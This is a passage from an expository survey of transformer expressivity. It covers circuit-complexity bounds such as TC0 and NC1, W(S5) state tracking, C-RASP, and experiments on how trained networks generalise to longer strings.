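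TC0 therefore contains every language that an exact softmax encoder recognises with a margin of at least $2^{-q(n)}$ for some polynomial $q$. This includes PARITY as recognised by Chiang and Cholak's basic encoder, whose margin shrinks only like $1/n^2$. An exact softmax encoder could recognise a language outside TC0 only if its margin shrank faster than $2^{-q(n)}$ for every polynomial $q$, and no computer could do this calculation on long strings.

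The case closest to real hardware, in which the transformer rounds after every addition, is less settled. Li and colleagues proved that such transformers with about log n bits stay in TC0 if they use fixed-point numbers, which all have the same number of digits after the point. They left the question open for floating-point numbers, even when the exponent has a constant number of bits.

### When the network reaches the ceiling

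Li and colleagues proved that transformers recognise everything the upper bounds allow if the width of their vectors may grow polynomially with n. Fixed-point transformers then recognise exactly the languages in TC0 with about log n bits per number, and exactly those in AC0 with a constant number of bits.

Large vectors make this possible because a single position can hold the entire string. Suppose that the vectors have at least n places and that position j puts its symbol in place j. On 1011, uniform attention at the last position gives (1/4, 0, 1/4, 1/4), which is the whole string divided by its length. A feed-forward layer restores the 1s and then has all the bits available at once. The remaining layers can copy a threshold circuit level by level. If s of the m inputs to a MAJORITY gate are 1s, two hidden units compute its output:

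$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - m + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - m)$$

A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1s, and 0 otherwise. With a constant number of bits, the sum s of the inputs eventually stops growing, so the network cannot evaluate MAJORITY gates with many inputs. It can still tell whether s is zero, which is enough to evaluate OR gates and, with NOT, AND gates. This fits the exact match with AC0.

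Kolaitis and Sengupta call the bounds "essentially tight" based on these theorems, but the theorems allow a different network for each input length. In Li and colleagues' definition, a language is recognisable if for every n there is a transformer for strings of length n, with its own weights, position encodings and width. Only the number of layers must stay the same. Like a non-uniform circuit family, such a collection of networks can recognise undecidable languages because each length can have its own network.

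The networks would also become impractically large as strings get longer. If each symbol has its own place in the vector, a string of 128,000 symbols needs vectors of at least 128,000 numbers, and a single square weight matrix of that size has about 16 billion entries.

The growth in width is necessary. Li and colleagues proved that transformers whose width grows only like log n recognise strictly fewer languages than those whose width may grow polynomially. A fixed width is not enough because there are too few possible networks to cover every language in non-uniform AC0. Consider languages defined by a set of pairs of positions for each length n, where a string is accepted if both positions in some pair hold a 1. A circuit can check this with one AND gate per pair and a single OR gate, so every such language is in non-uniform AC0. For n = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs, which give $2^{499{,}500}$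 different languages at that length.

An encoder with four layers, one head per layer, vectors of 16 numbers and 10 bits per number needs 160,000 bits for its position encodings at 1,000 positions, and roughly 50,000 more for its weights. There are fewer than $2^{250{,}000}$ encoders of this size, so most of the languages have no encoder of this size that recognises them. Larger encoders have the same problem on longer inputs, because the number of pairs grows like $n^2$ while the number of bits in a fixed-width encoder grows only like $n \log n$.

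This argument uses arbitrary sets of pairs, most of which have no short description, so it does not settle whether fixed-width encoders with about log n bits recognise every language in uniform TC0.

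## Languages that seem to lie beyond the ceiling

Softmax encoders with about log n bits of precision recognise only languages in TC0. But nobody has proved that even one language a computer can decide in polynomial time lies outside TC0, so the standard examples of languages too hard for encoders rest on an unproved assumption.

Researchers pick languages that are complete for some larger class, to make the assumption that these languages lie outside TC0 as safe as possible. A complete language belongs to the class, and TC0 circuits can translate every other language in the class into it. If one complete language were in TC0, the whole class would be. For NC1, researchers use W(S5), the language of sequences of rearrangements that return five objects to their original order.

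### Three objects need one gate

Three objects are enough to show how an automaton handles such a language. Put cups A, B and C in a row, and let the symbol s swap the cups in the first two places and t swap those in the last two. A finite automaton needs six states, one for each order of the cups. On ststst it goes through these states:

| Symbol read | start | s | t | s | t | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
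| Order of the cups | ABC | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB | ACB | ABC |

The cups are back in their original order, so the automaton accepts. It rejects stst, which ends in CAB.

A circuit can check whether a string returns the cups to their places without following them step by step. In a string of even length, split into pairs of symbols, ss and tt change nothing, st moves every cup one place round in one direction, and ts moves every cup one place round in the other. The cups return to their places exactly when the numbers of st and ts pairs differ by a multiple of 3. To test this, the circuit counts each t at an odd position once and each t at an even position twice, and accepts if the total is divisible by 3. The total is 6 for ststst, which is accepted, and 4 for stst, which is rejected. A single gate that tests divisibility by 3 is enough for each even length, and strings of odd length never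 restore the order. The language is therefore in ACC0, and so in TC0.

A longer version of this trick works for four objects. No one has found one for five.

### Five objects can encode any formula

Barrington proved in 1989 that W(S5) is complete for NC1. His proof turns a Boolean formula into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects that leaves every object in place if the formula is false and moves every object if it is true.

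Take the formula "x and y". Let β move the objects at places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and let γ move them to places 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The sequence has four steps:

1. apply β if x is true
2. apply γ if y is true
3. undo β if x is true
4. undo γ if y is true

If x is false, the sequence applies γ and undoes it, or does nothing. If y is false, the same holds for β. In these cases every object ends where it started. If both are true, the objects move as follows:

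| Starting place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| after γ | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| after undoing β | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| after undoing γ | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The result is a single cycle through all five places, 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. β and γ are also cycles through all five places, so the result of one "and" can serve as the β or γ of another, after renumbering the places. The construction for "not" starts with a sequence that produces the reverse of some cycle when the formula is true, and always applies the cycle itself at the end. The result is the cycle when the formula is false and no change when it is true. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not".

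Each "and" uses the sequences of its two parts twice, so a formula of depth $d$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^d$ symbols. At depth $c \log_2 n$, the length is at most $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in $n$. Each symbol depends on a single input bit, so translating the formula adds no circuit depth. TC0 circuits for W(S5) would therefore give TC0 circuits for every language in NC1.

With three cups, the same four steps always either rotate all three or leave them in place. Two rotations give the same result in either order, so an "and" of two "ands" always leaves the cups in place and the encoding fails. With four cups, it fails one level of nesting later.

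### Following objects through a series of changes

Language model researchers call this kind of problem state tracking. For example, five people each hold a gift, a text describes a long series of swaps, and the question is who holds what at the end. The swaps can produce every rearrangement of the five gifts, so if the text may also contain lines that change nothing, the task is as hard as W(S5). Asking about only one gift doesn't make it easier, because a circuit that could follow any single gift could follow all five in parallel and check whether each had returned to its original owner.

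If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed encoder with about log n bits of precision can do this in one pass for series of every length. A deep encoder may still handle long series, because each extra layer allows one more round of merging automaton tables, which doubles the length it can handle.

Changes are much easier to track when each sentence gives an object's current location, as in "the key is in the kitchen", because only the latest sentence about that object matters. Finding that sentence is a star-free task, which masked hard attention can do. The difficulty comes from changes whose effect depends on everything before them.

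### Formulas, graphs and grammars

Evaluating a Boolean formula means deciding whether an expression such as (0 ∨ 1) ∧ ¬0 is true. Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is complete for NC1, so placing it beyond the ceiling requires the same assumption as for W(S5). Checking that such an expression is well formed takes only a running total, which an encoder can compute by averaging.

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two given points in a network, where the input lists the pairs of linked points. The obvious parallel method finds the points within 2 steps of each other, then within 4, then within 8, so longer paths need more rounds. The problem is complete for L, the languages that a program can decide with logarithmic memory, if links work in both directions. With one-way links, it is complete for NL, which also lets the program guess which link to follow.

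In universal context-free recognition, the input contains a grammar as well as a string, and the question is whether the grammar generates the string. The problem is complete for P, the languages that a program can decide in polynomial time, if rules may replace a symbol with nothing. Such rules can imitate a circuit:

- An AND gate A with inputs B and C becomes the rule A → BC, so A can vanish only if both B and C can.
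- An OR gate becomes two rules, A → B and A → C.
- An input with value 1 becomes a symbol that can vanish, and an input with value 0 becomes a symbol with no rule.

The grammar's symbol for the output gate can derive the empty string exactly when the circuit outputs 1. The circuit doesn't need NOT gates if it has a second copy of each gate, with the copy holding the opposite value. Even deciding whether a grammar generates the empty string is therefore as hard as evaluating any circuit of polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal used this problem as an example in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assuming that L and P differ.

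| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
| W(S5), evaluating Boolean formulas | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| connectivity, two-way links | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| connectivity, one-way links | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| universal context-free recognition | P | TC0 ≠ P |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so the assumptions become safer further down. If TC0 differs from NC1, it differs from all the others.

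### The permanent needs no assumption

The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s counts assignments. Suppose entry $a_{i,j}$ is 1 if worker $i$ can do job $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{perm}(A) = \sum_{\pi} a_{1,\pi(1)}\, a_{2,\pi(2)} \cdots a_{n,\pi(n)}$$

is the number of ways to give every worker a different job, where the sum runs over all orderings $\pi$ of the jobs. For three workers with rows 110, 011 and 101 it is 2. To make a language, take the strings that encode a matrix and a number $k$ no larger than its permanent.

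Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside uniform TC0. In outline, the argument shows that uniform TC0 circuits for it would make impossible things easy:

1. Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every problem in P reduces to such a count, so P would equal uniform TC0.
2. Apply this to inputs padded to exponential length. Every problem solvable in exponential time would then have threshold circuits of exponential size but constant depth, with wiring that a program can look up quickly.
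3. A MAJORITY gate with exponentially many inputs asks whether at least half of exponentially many cases hold. This is a counting question, and by assumption a program could answer it in polynomial time. It could do so for one level of the circuit after another, and the number of levels is constant.
4. Every problem solvable in exponential time would therefore be solvable in polynomial time. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 rules this out.

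Therefore, no encoder with about log n bits and easily computed position encodings can recognise the permanent language. We learn little about encoders in particular from this result, since the best known methods for the permanent take around $2^n$ steps on any computer. The result also doesn't cover arbitrary position encodings, because the second step of the argument needs uniform circuits.

The permanent is also the polynomial at the centre of the VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ on the size of circuits that add and multiply, and that OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Threshold circuits work on single bits instead. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that circuits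 of AND, OR and NOT gates with polynomial size and depth about $(\log n)^2$ cannot solve these counting problems. This claim would also put the permanent outside non-uniform TC0, but VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the claim.

### TC0 and NC1 in December 2026

It is still unknown whether TC0 differs from NC1, or even from P. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed TC0 versus P as open in August 2026, before AI systems settled a series of old problems in complexity theory. Fortnow's catalogue of the OpenAI results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. One proves that algorithms limited to logarithmic memory can decide no more problems with random choices than without them, but none proves that TC0 differs from NC1.

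A newer sign that TC0 ≠ NC1 remains unproven comes from November. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes super-polynomial lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth two as a major open problem. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have solved it, because it would show that threshold circuits for W(S5) need more than polynomial size at every constant depth, including two.

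A result reported in early December comes closer to circuits but doesn't bear on the question. It shows that circuits need more than linearly many gates, by a factor of a power of log n, to decide whether all items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two mathematicians, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found it inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. Only weeks earlier, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) had listed the best explicit lower bounds for general circuits as 3.1n gates, or 3.5n according to a recent preprint.

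Constant-depth circuits can easily decide whether all items differ, because they can compare every pair at once. W(S5), by contrast, needs only linearly many gates if the depth can grow with the input length, as does every regular language, so a proof that it lies outside TC0 would have to use the limit on depth.

P versus NP is also open, and Fortnow says in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are no good approaches to it. A proof that P ≠ NP would still not settle whether TC0 equals P.

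The common belief that TC0 and NC1 differ could be wrong, as the exponential-time hypothesis was. That hypothesis, from 1999, was that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and many hardness results depended on it. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the results derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

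A proof that TC0 = NC1 would remove the argument against encoders recognising W(S5), but it would not show that a fixed encoder can recognise it. It would show that threshold circuits can, and only encoders whose width grows with the input are known to match those circuits.

### Why encoders are hard to rule out

Proving limits on transformers directly, without going through TC0, avoids the open question. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) does this for masked softmax transformers with any constant number of layers.

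Their task is a chain of table lookups. The input contains $L$ tables, with the last table in the chain placed first, and ends with a query $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$. The chain starts from a given value, which the first table turns into $i_1$. Each later table takes the current value and one number from the query and returns the next value:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell)$$

The answer is $i_L$. With future masking, the positions that hold the tables cannot attend to the query, so they have no information about which entries matter. In an unmasked encoder, each table entry can attend to the query to get its number, then to the entry that follows it in the next table. Repeating this joins the tables in pairs, then in fours, so an encoder needs only about $\log L$ layers.

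Chen and colleagues proved that a masked transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number cannot solve the task if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

With one more layer, $Hdp$ need only grow like a power of $\log n$. The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption, but it concerns enormous inputs. For a two-layer network with one head, 16 numbers per position and 16 bits per number, the condition holds only for inputs of at least about $10^{616}$ symbols.

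The proof depends on masking, and similar limits for encoders are likely to be hard to prove. Hahn suggested in a footnote that they would imply major new lower bounds for threshold circuits. Chen and colleagues work out the argument and show that ruling out encoders of size $n^{\varepsilon}$ would imply such bounds.

A simple construction shows why encoders and circuits are closely linked. If a threshold circuit of constant depth has no more wires than the string has positions, each position can stand for one wire. The position encoding stores the wire's starting gate, its ending gate and the number of inputs to its starting gate. In each round, a position attends to all wires that end at its own wire's starting gate and averages their values. This average is the proportion of 1s among the gate's inputs, from which a feed-forward layer computes the gate's output. After an initial layer reads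 the input bits, each attention layer evaluates one level of the circuit. Wider vectors and more heads allow for more wires.

So if small encoders cannot do a task, neither can circuits of this kind. Complexity theorists can prove very little about what such circuits cannot do. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth $d$ need at least about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires for PARITY, for some constant $c > 1$. This is barely more than $n$ once the circuit has a few levels. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the random restrictions used to prove lower bounds for AC0 circuits don't help here, because a MAJORITY gate still depends on the inputs left free.

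The construction does not work with masking, because a position near the start of the string cannot represent a wire whose value depends on later symbols. Chen and colleagues could therefore prove a limit for masked transformers without first solving an open problem about circuits.

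## What training finds, and whether it holds on longer strings

Training searches for weights using a finite set of strings, and a network with enough parameters can memorise short strings without learning a rule that works at every length. Experimenters therefore train on short strings and test on longer ones. Success on the longer strings, called length generalisation, is the closest an experiment can come to recognition in the formal sense.

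### The first experiments

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 27 languages in 2020. The transformers were masked and small, with at most four layers, four heads and vectors of 32 numbers. For most languages the training set held 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The network read only strings from the language, and after each symbol it had to predict which symbols could legally come next. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right, so guessing scores close to 0 per cent rather than 50.

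Transformers easily learned to track running balances. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, networks with masking and no position encoding scored 100 per cent on DYCK-1 and 99 per cent on Boolean expressions with five operators. The trained networks also worked like the hand-built one for SHUFFLE-DYCK. Their attention weights were almost uniform, and the attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the balance divided by the number of symbols read.

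Regular languages gave much less even results. These are the accuracies of networks with position encodings:

| Language | Training lengths | Accuracy at those lengths | Longer lengths | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)\* | 2–50 | 100% | 51–100 | 100% |
| strings over {0, 1, 2} whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 2–50 | 100% | 51–100 | 68.7% |
| balanced brackets, one type, depth at most 2 | 2–100 | 74.6% | 101–200 | 3.1% |
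| (aa)\* | 2–500 | 100% | 502–600 | 0% |
| PARITY (even number of 1s) | 2–50 | 68.7% | 51–100 | 0% |

The LSTMs scored 100 per cent in every cell of this table. On PARITY, transformers with masking alone reached only 22 per cent, even at the training lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues explain that in these transformers every position in a string of 1s holds the same vector, so the network gives 11 and 111 the same output.

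The perfect score on (aa)\* at the training lengths came from memorising the position encodings. Removing the connections that carry each position's old vector past the attention step cut accuracy from 100 to 1.3 per cent. An encoding that alternates between 1 and −1 then raised accuracy to 100 per cent at both the short and the long lengths. The same encoding gave 0 per cent on (aaaa)\*, which has a period of four.

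Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers generalise on star-free languages of dot-depth 1 and fail on the rest. This fitted their data, but later experiments contradicted it. Dot-depth measures how many levels of concatenation a star-free expression must nest. Of the languages in the table, only (ab)\* has dot-depth 1.

### Tests on strings of up to 500 symbols

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to see whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks generalise. Their transformers were unmasked encoders with five layers and vectors of 64 numbers. The team trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols, tested on strings of 41 to 500, and reported the best result over ten random starts and five ways of encoding position.

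Most of the tasks ask for an output string, so they test whether a network can compute a function rather than recognise a language. PARITY is a recognition task because its answer is a single symbol. The best encoder scored 52.0 per cent on it, where guessing gives 50. Encoders reached 96.4 per cent on checking whether the first and last symbols match, and 91.9 per cent on sorting strings over five symbols. Sorting is context-sensitive, two levels above the regular tasks in the Chomsky hierarchy, yet encoders did better on it than on three of the four regular tasks. A simple recurrent network scored 100 per cent on all four regular tasks.

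Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers fail on longer strings because the position encodings take values that did not occur in training. They trained an encoder to reverse strings and found that its first-layer vectors for strings of length 50 resembled those for length 40, while those for length 150 were completely different.

Two years later, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained networks to read a string and accept or reject it, which is the task the theorems describe. Their transformers were masked, with five layers, about 64,000 parameters and sine and cosine position encodings. For each of 18 languages, the training set held 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test set held strings of up to 500. Half of the strings were outside the language. The researchers generated some of these at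 random and made others by changing a few symbols in a valid string, because random strings are often too easy to reject.

They ran each experiment in two ways. In one, the strings that decided when to stop training were no longer than the training strings. In the other, these strings could have up to 80 symbols, which gives the search a hint about longer inputs. The table shows the average of ten runs for the first set-up and the best of 40 runs for the second:

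| Language | Average, no long strings | Best, with the hint | Best LSTM, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and last symbols match | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FIRST (starts with a 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAJORITY | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (01)\* | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DYCK-2 with depth at most 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| PARITY | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The transformer's score on MAJORITY is rounded up from just under 1. Butoi and colleagues found that, on (01)\* and the bracket language, the transformer did worst on strings one or two changes away from being valid. For most languages, larger networks did not improve accuracy.

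Their result on (01)\* does not contradict the 100 per cent that Bhattamishra's group measured on (ab)\*, the same language with different letters, because that group tested prediction of the legal next symbols in valid strings, not recognition. In a valid string of (ab)\*, the legal next symbols depend only on the current symbol. An a must be followed by b, and a b by either a or the end of the string. The network never has to remember a mistake, because valid strings contain none. A recogniser has to reject a string of 500 symbols even if the only wrong symbol is near the start.

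Results on FIRST also depend on the set-up. Chiang and Cholak's networks often failed on long strings after training on short ones, but the transformers of Butoi and colleagues almost always succeeded on strings of length up to 500.

### C-RASP with information about positions

C-RASP, the counting language that describes the running balances for DYCK-1, helps explain why a network learns MAJORITY and fails on PARITY. Neither the Chomsky hierarchy nor dot-depth explains this difference. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP to make a prediction about training.

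A C-RASP program can count the positions that satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, compare two counts, choose between two counts based on a condition, and combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not".

Huang and colleagues add two kinds of information about position. A periodic predicate repeats after a fixed number of positions, such as "$i$ is even". A local relation limits a count to positions at a bounded distance, such as $j = i-1$. This program recognises the strings that contain ab:

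$$\begin{aligned}
C(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i,\ j = i-1\,]\ Q_a(j) \\
P(i) &:= C(i) \ge 1 \\
M(i) &:= Q_b(i) \wedge P(i) \\
N(i) &:= \#[\,j \le i\,]\ M(j) \\
Y(i) &:= N(i) \ge 1
\end{aligned}$$

$C$ counts the a's directly before position $i$, so it is 0 or 1, and $P$ records whether there is one. $M$ marks each b that completes an ab, and $N$ counts the marks. On abba:

| | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
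| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $N$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last entry of $Y$ is 1, so the program accepts. If a and b are the only letters, the local relation is unnecessary, since any string with an a somewhere before a b must contain ab. A third letter makes the relation necessary, because acb has an a before the b but no ab. This agrees with Li and Cotterell's results, in which networks without position encodings did poorly on this language.

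PARITY has no C-RASP program, even with periodic and local information. A program can count the 1s and test whether a position is odd, but it has no operation that tests whether a count is odd. C-RASP also can't express the set of strings over {a, b, e} whose last symbol other than e is a b. A program can't tell which came last by counting a's and b's, and a local relation reaches back only a fixed distance, within which there may be only e's. This is the second language in the table from 2020, written with other letters. It is star-free, and a transformer with masked hard attention can recognise it by attending to the nearest symbol that isn't an e.

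### Why a fixed program carries over to longer strings

The theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers the masked transformers that give the right output on every string of up to $n/2$ symbols, and picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights, and a penalty on attention scores that come from the position encodings alone. It does not count the width of the vectors.

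If the target language has a C-RASP program with periodic and local information, then for every $n$ beyond some length $N_0$, any network the learner picks after training on strings of up to $n/2$ symbols is correct on all strings of up to $n$ symbols.

Because a single program works at every length, the complexity of the chosen networks stays below a fixed limit. Infinitely many networks satisfy this limit, since their width can vary, but the proof relies on the fact that they carry out only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the learner can no longer pick that algorithm once the training strings are long enough to include its mistake. Suppose three wrong algorithms are simple enough to compete with the right one, and they first make mistakes at lengths 12, 30 and 75. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols rules out the first two,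 but the learner may still pick the third, which fails from length 75 onwards.

For tasks with no such solution, Huang and colleagues limit how much information can pass from one half of the string to the other. In the networks that the theorem covers, attention sorts the earlier positions into a fixed number of kinds and delivers one aggregate for each kind. The information that reaches the second half about the first therefore fits in $C \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the length of each half and $C$ depends only on the network. With $C = 20$ and a first half of 1,000 bits, that is about 200 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ possible first halves and only about $2^{200}$ messages, so the network must treat some different first halves as identical and cannot check whether the second half repeats the first.

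The same argument rules out generalisation to longer inputs for copying arbitrary strings and adding $n$-digit numbers, because the networks that the idealised learner picks for these tasks must become more complex as $n$ grows.

Unlike this learner, real training uses only a sample of the short strings and does not minimise this complexity measure, so it may stop at a solution that is not the simplest. The theorem also assumes attention scores multiplied by the logarithm of the length, and it gives no estimate of $N_0$. Its guarantee covers networks with learned position encodings or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (April 2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP for alphabets that grow with the input, and notes that the guarantees for both languages depend on an idealised learner of this kind.

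### How the predictions fared

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on masked networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. They used 17 of the regular languages from the 2020 study and eight other tasks, such as copying and MAJORITY. They chose each network's size by its accuracy on strings shorter than 100 symbols, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are a fair test of length generalisation.

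Of the 17 regular languages, 13 have C-RASP programs and the other four provably have none. Trained transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 and failed to on the four. Where a program needs no position information, networks without position encodings generalised too. As predicted, copying was easy when no symbol was repeated, because the network can then find its place by looking for the current symbol, and hard when symbols could repeat.

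These results replace the dot-depth hypothesis of 2020. C-RASP has programs for balanced brackets at any fixed depth, a family that includes languages of every dot-depth, but it has no program for the language about the last symbol other than e, which has dot-depth 2. In 2020 Bhattamishra's group argued that a network with masking alone cannot learn brackets with a depth limit of 2 or more, because every position in a run of opening brackets gets the same vector. That argument does not apply to Huang's networks, because they read a special start symbol first, which makes the average change along the run.

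Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an exact test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program without position information. The test runs in time polynomial in the number of different ways that strings can act on the language's automaton. The paper illustrates the test with two similar-looking languages. Strings in the first are built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second from ab and aabb. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols performed very differently on the two.

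A C-RASP program can follow the first language by keeping two tallies. The first adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It is −1 after b, where the next symbol must be b, and also after bba, where the next symbol must be a, so it alone cannot determine the next symbol. The second adds 1 for each b that takes the first tally from 0 to −1 and subtracts 1 for each b that takes it from −1 to −2. It separates the two cases because it is 1 after b and 0 after bba.

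In the second language, the total is 1 after *a*, where either letter may follow, and also after *aab*, where only *b* may. A second tally cannot separate these cases. In both, the next *b* takes the total from 1 to 0 and completes a block, so every tally updates the same way on that *b*. A tally that returns to zero after each block must therefore have the same value before that *b* in both cases. A tally that does not return to zero drifts as blocks accumulate, and after many blocks its value no longer identifies the case.

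Yang and colleagues proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that layers of such bounded tallies can recognise. They include every language that temporal logic can define using only the operator "at some earlier position". Transformers with leftmost attention recognise this same class, as do those with softmax attention and rounded weights. Every regular language in C-RASP is star-free, but C-RASP does not contain every star-free language.

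A count that depends on an earlier count needs another layer of attention. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang studied transformers that round to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. They showed that these transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP programs of the same depth, and that deeper programs define more languages than shallower ones. The theory predicted how many layers a transformer without position encodings needs to generalise to longer strings on a family of tasks with sequential dependencies. Their experiments supported this prediction.

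In the largest test so far, Yang and colleagues trained masked GPT-2-style networks without position encodings on 125 regular languages. For each language, they used 10,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The network had to predict the state of the language's automaton after every symbol. For languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed close to perfect far beyond length 50, but for the others it collapsed soon after length 50.

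For each language, the researchers took the network sizes that were perfect at the training lengths and kept the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and their main graph shows the best of these. Because this procedure favours success, the successes show what training can find after a long search, with the automaton's states supplied as labels. The failures are stronger evidence, since the same search found no network that stayed accurate on longer strings for the languages outside C-RASP.

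### Why training misses a recogniser that exists

Chiang and Cholak's encoder for PARITY proves that suitable weights exist. But Hahn and Rofin showed that any weights that let a transformer answer PARITY confidently are isolated, so tiny changes to them ruin its answers on long strings.

Let the network output 1 or −1. Add a small random change to every weight except the position encodings, and take the average squared change in the output over all strings of length $n$. Researchers call this quantity sharpness. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long strings it is at least about

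$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

where average sensitivity again counts the positions at which a flipped bit changes the answer. The bound holds however small the change to the weights, provided that the vectors have more than 12 numbers for each layer, and up to an error that shrinks exponentially with the width. For PARITY the ratio is $n/n = 1$. A network that output 0 on every string, halfway between the two answers, would be exactly this far from PARITY. For MAJORITY the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which tends to zero, so the theorem sets no limit there.

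If training misses such a point slightly, the network fails once the strings are long enough, so it can be right on every training string and still fail on longer ones.

The experiments trained unmasked encoders on one string length at a time, from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and FIRST it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed with length. In 39 successful runs on PARITY at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero. So encoders can learn PARITY at a single short length.

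Hahn and Rofin also tested which rule a network learns when its examples fit several. They made random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and trained encoders on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The encoders learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap grew with fewer examples. No function is more sensitive than PARITY, so this bias makes PARITY harder to learn whenever the examples also fit another rule. The theorem describes the loss surface but not the path training takes across it, so it makes failure likely without proving it.

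Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, offer a different reason for failure on longer strings, which is that transformers learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a network that reproduces an automaton's states on strings of $T$ symbols with far fewer than $T$ layers. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers is proportional to $\log T$, and that the number need not grow with $T$ unless the automaton contains something like the rearrangements of five objects. Their construction uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem to break an automaton into modular counters and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite.

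In the shortcut for PARITY, attention counts the 1s and a feed-forward layer turns the count into 0 or 1. As the count rises through 0, 1, 2, 3, the output must go 0, 1, 0, 1, and each turn of this zigzag takes about one hidden unit. The width of the feed-forward layer in the general construction therefore grows in proportion to the string length $T$. A network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols needs about 50 turns, and its training doesn't determine the output at a count of 51.

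Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces shortcuts for many kinds of automata. The learned shortcuts did poorly on lengths not seen in training, and did worse than recurrent networks when the training labels were less informative. This fits the 2020 results, in which networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on (aa)\* up to length 500 and 0 per cent just beyond it.

### Which theory predicts training best

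The four classes of language that proofs have connected with transformers make different predictions. TC0, the upper bound for realistic precision, contains all six languages below, so it would predict nothing about them. The other three disagree with one another:

| Language | Star-free (masked hard attention) | "Earlier" alone (softmax with rounded weights) | C-RASP without positions | Accuracy of trained networks on longer strings |
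|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts with a 1 | yes | yes | yes | 98% on average, 100% at best |
| MAJORITY | no | no | yes | 97% on average, almost 100% at best |
| (ab)\* | yes | no | yes | 86% to 100% at best |
| last symbol other than e is a b | yes | no | no | 69% |
| PARITY | no | no | no | 52% to 60% at best |
| no more b's than the square of the number of a's | no | no | no | 94% to 97% at best |

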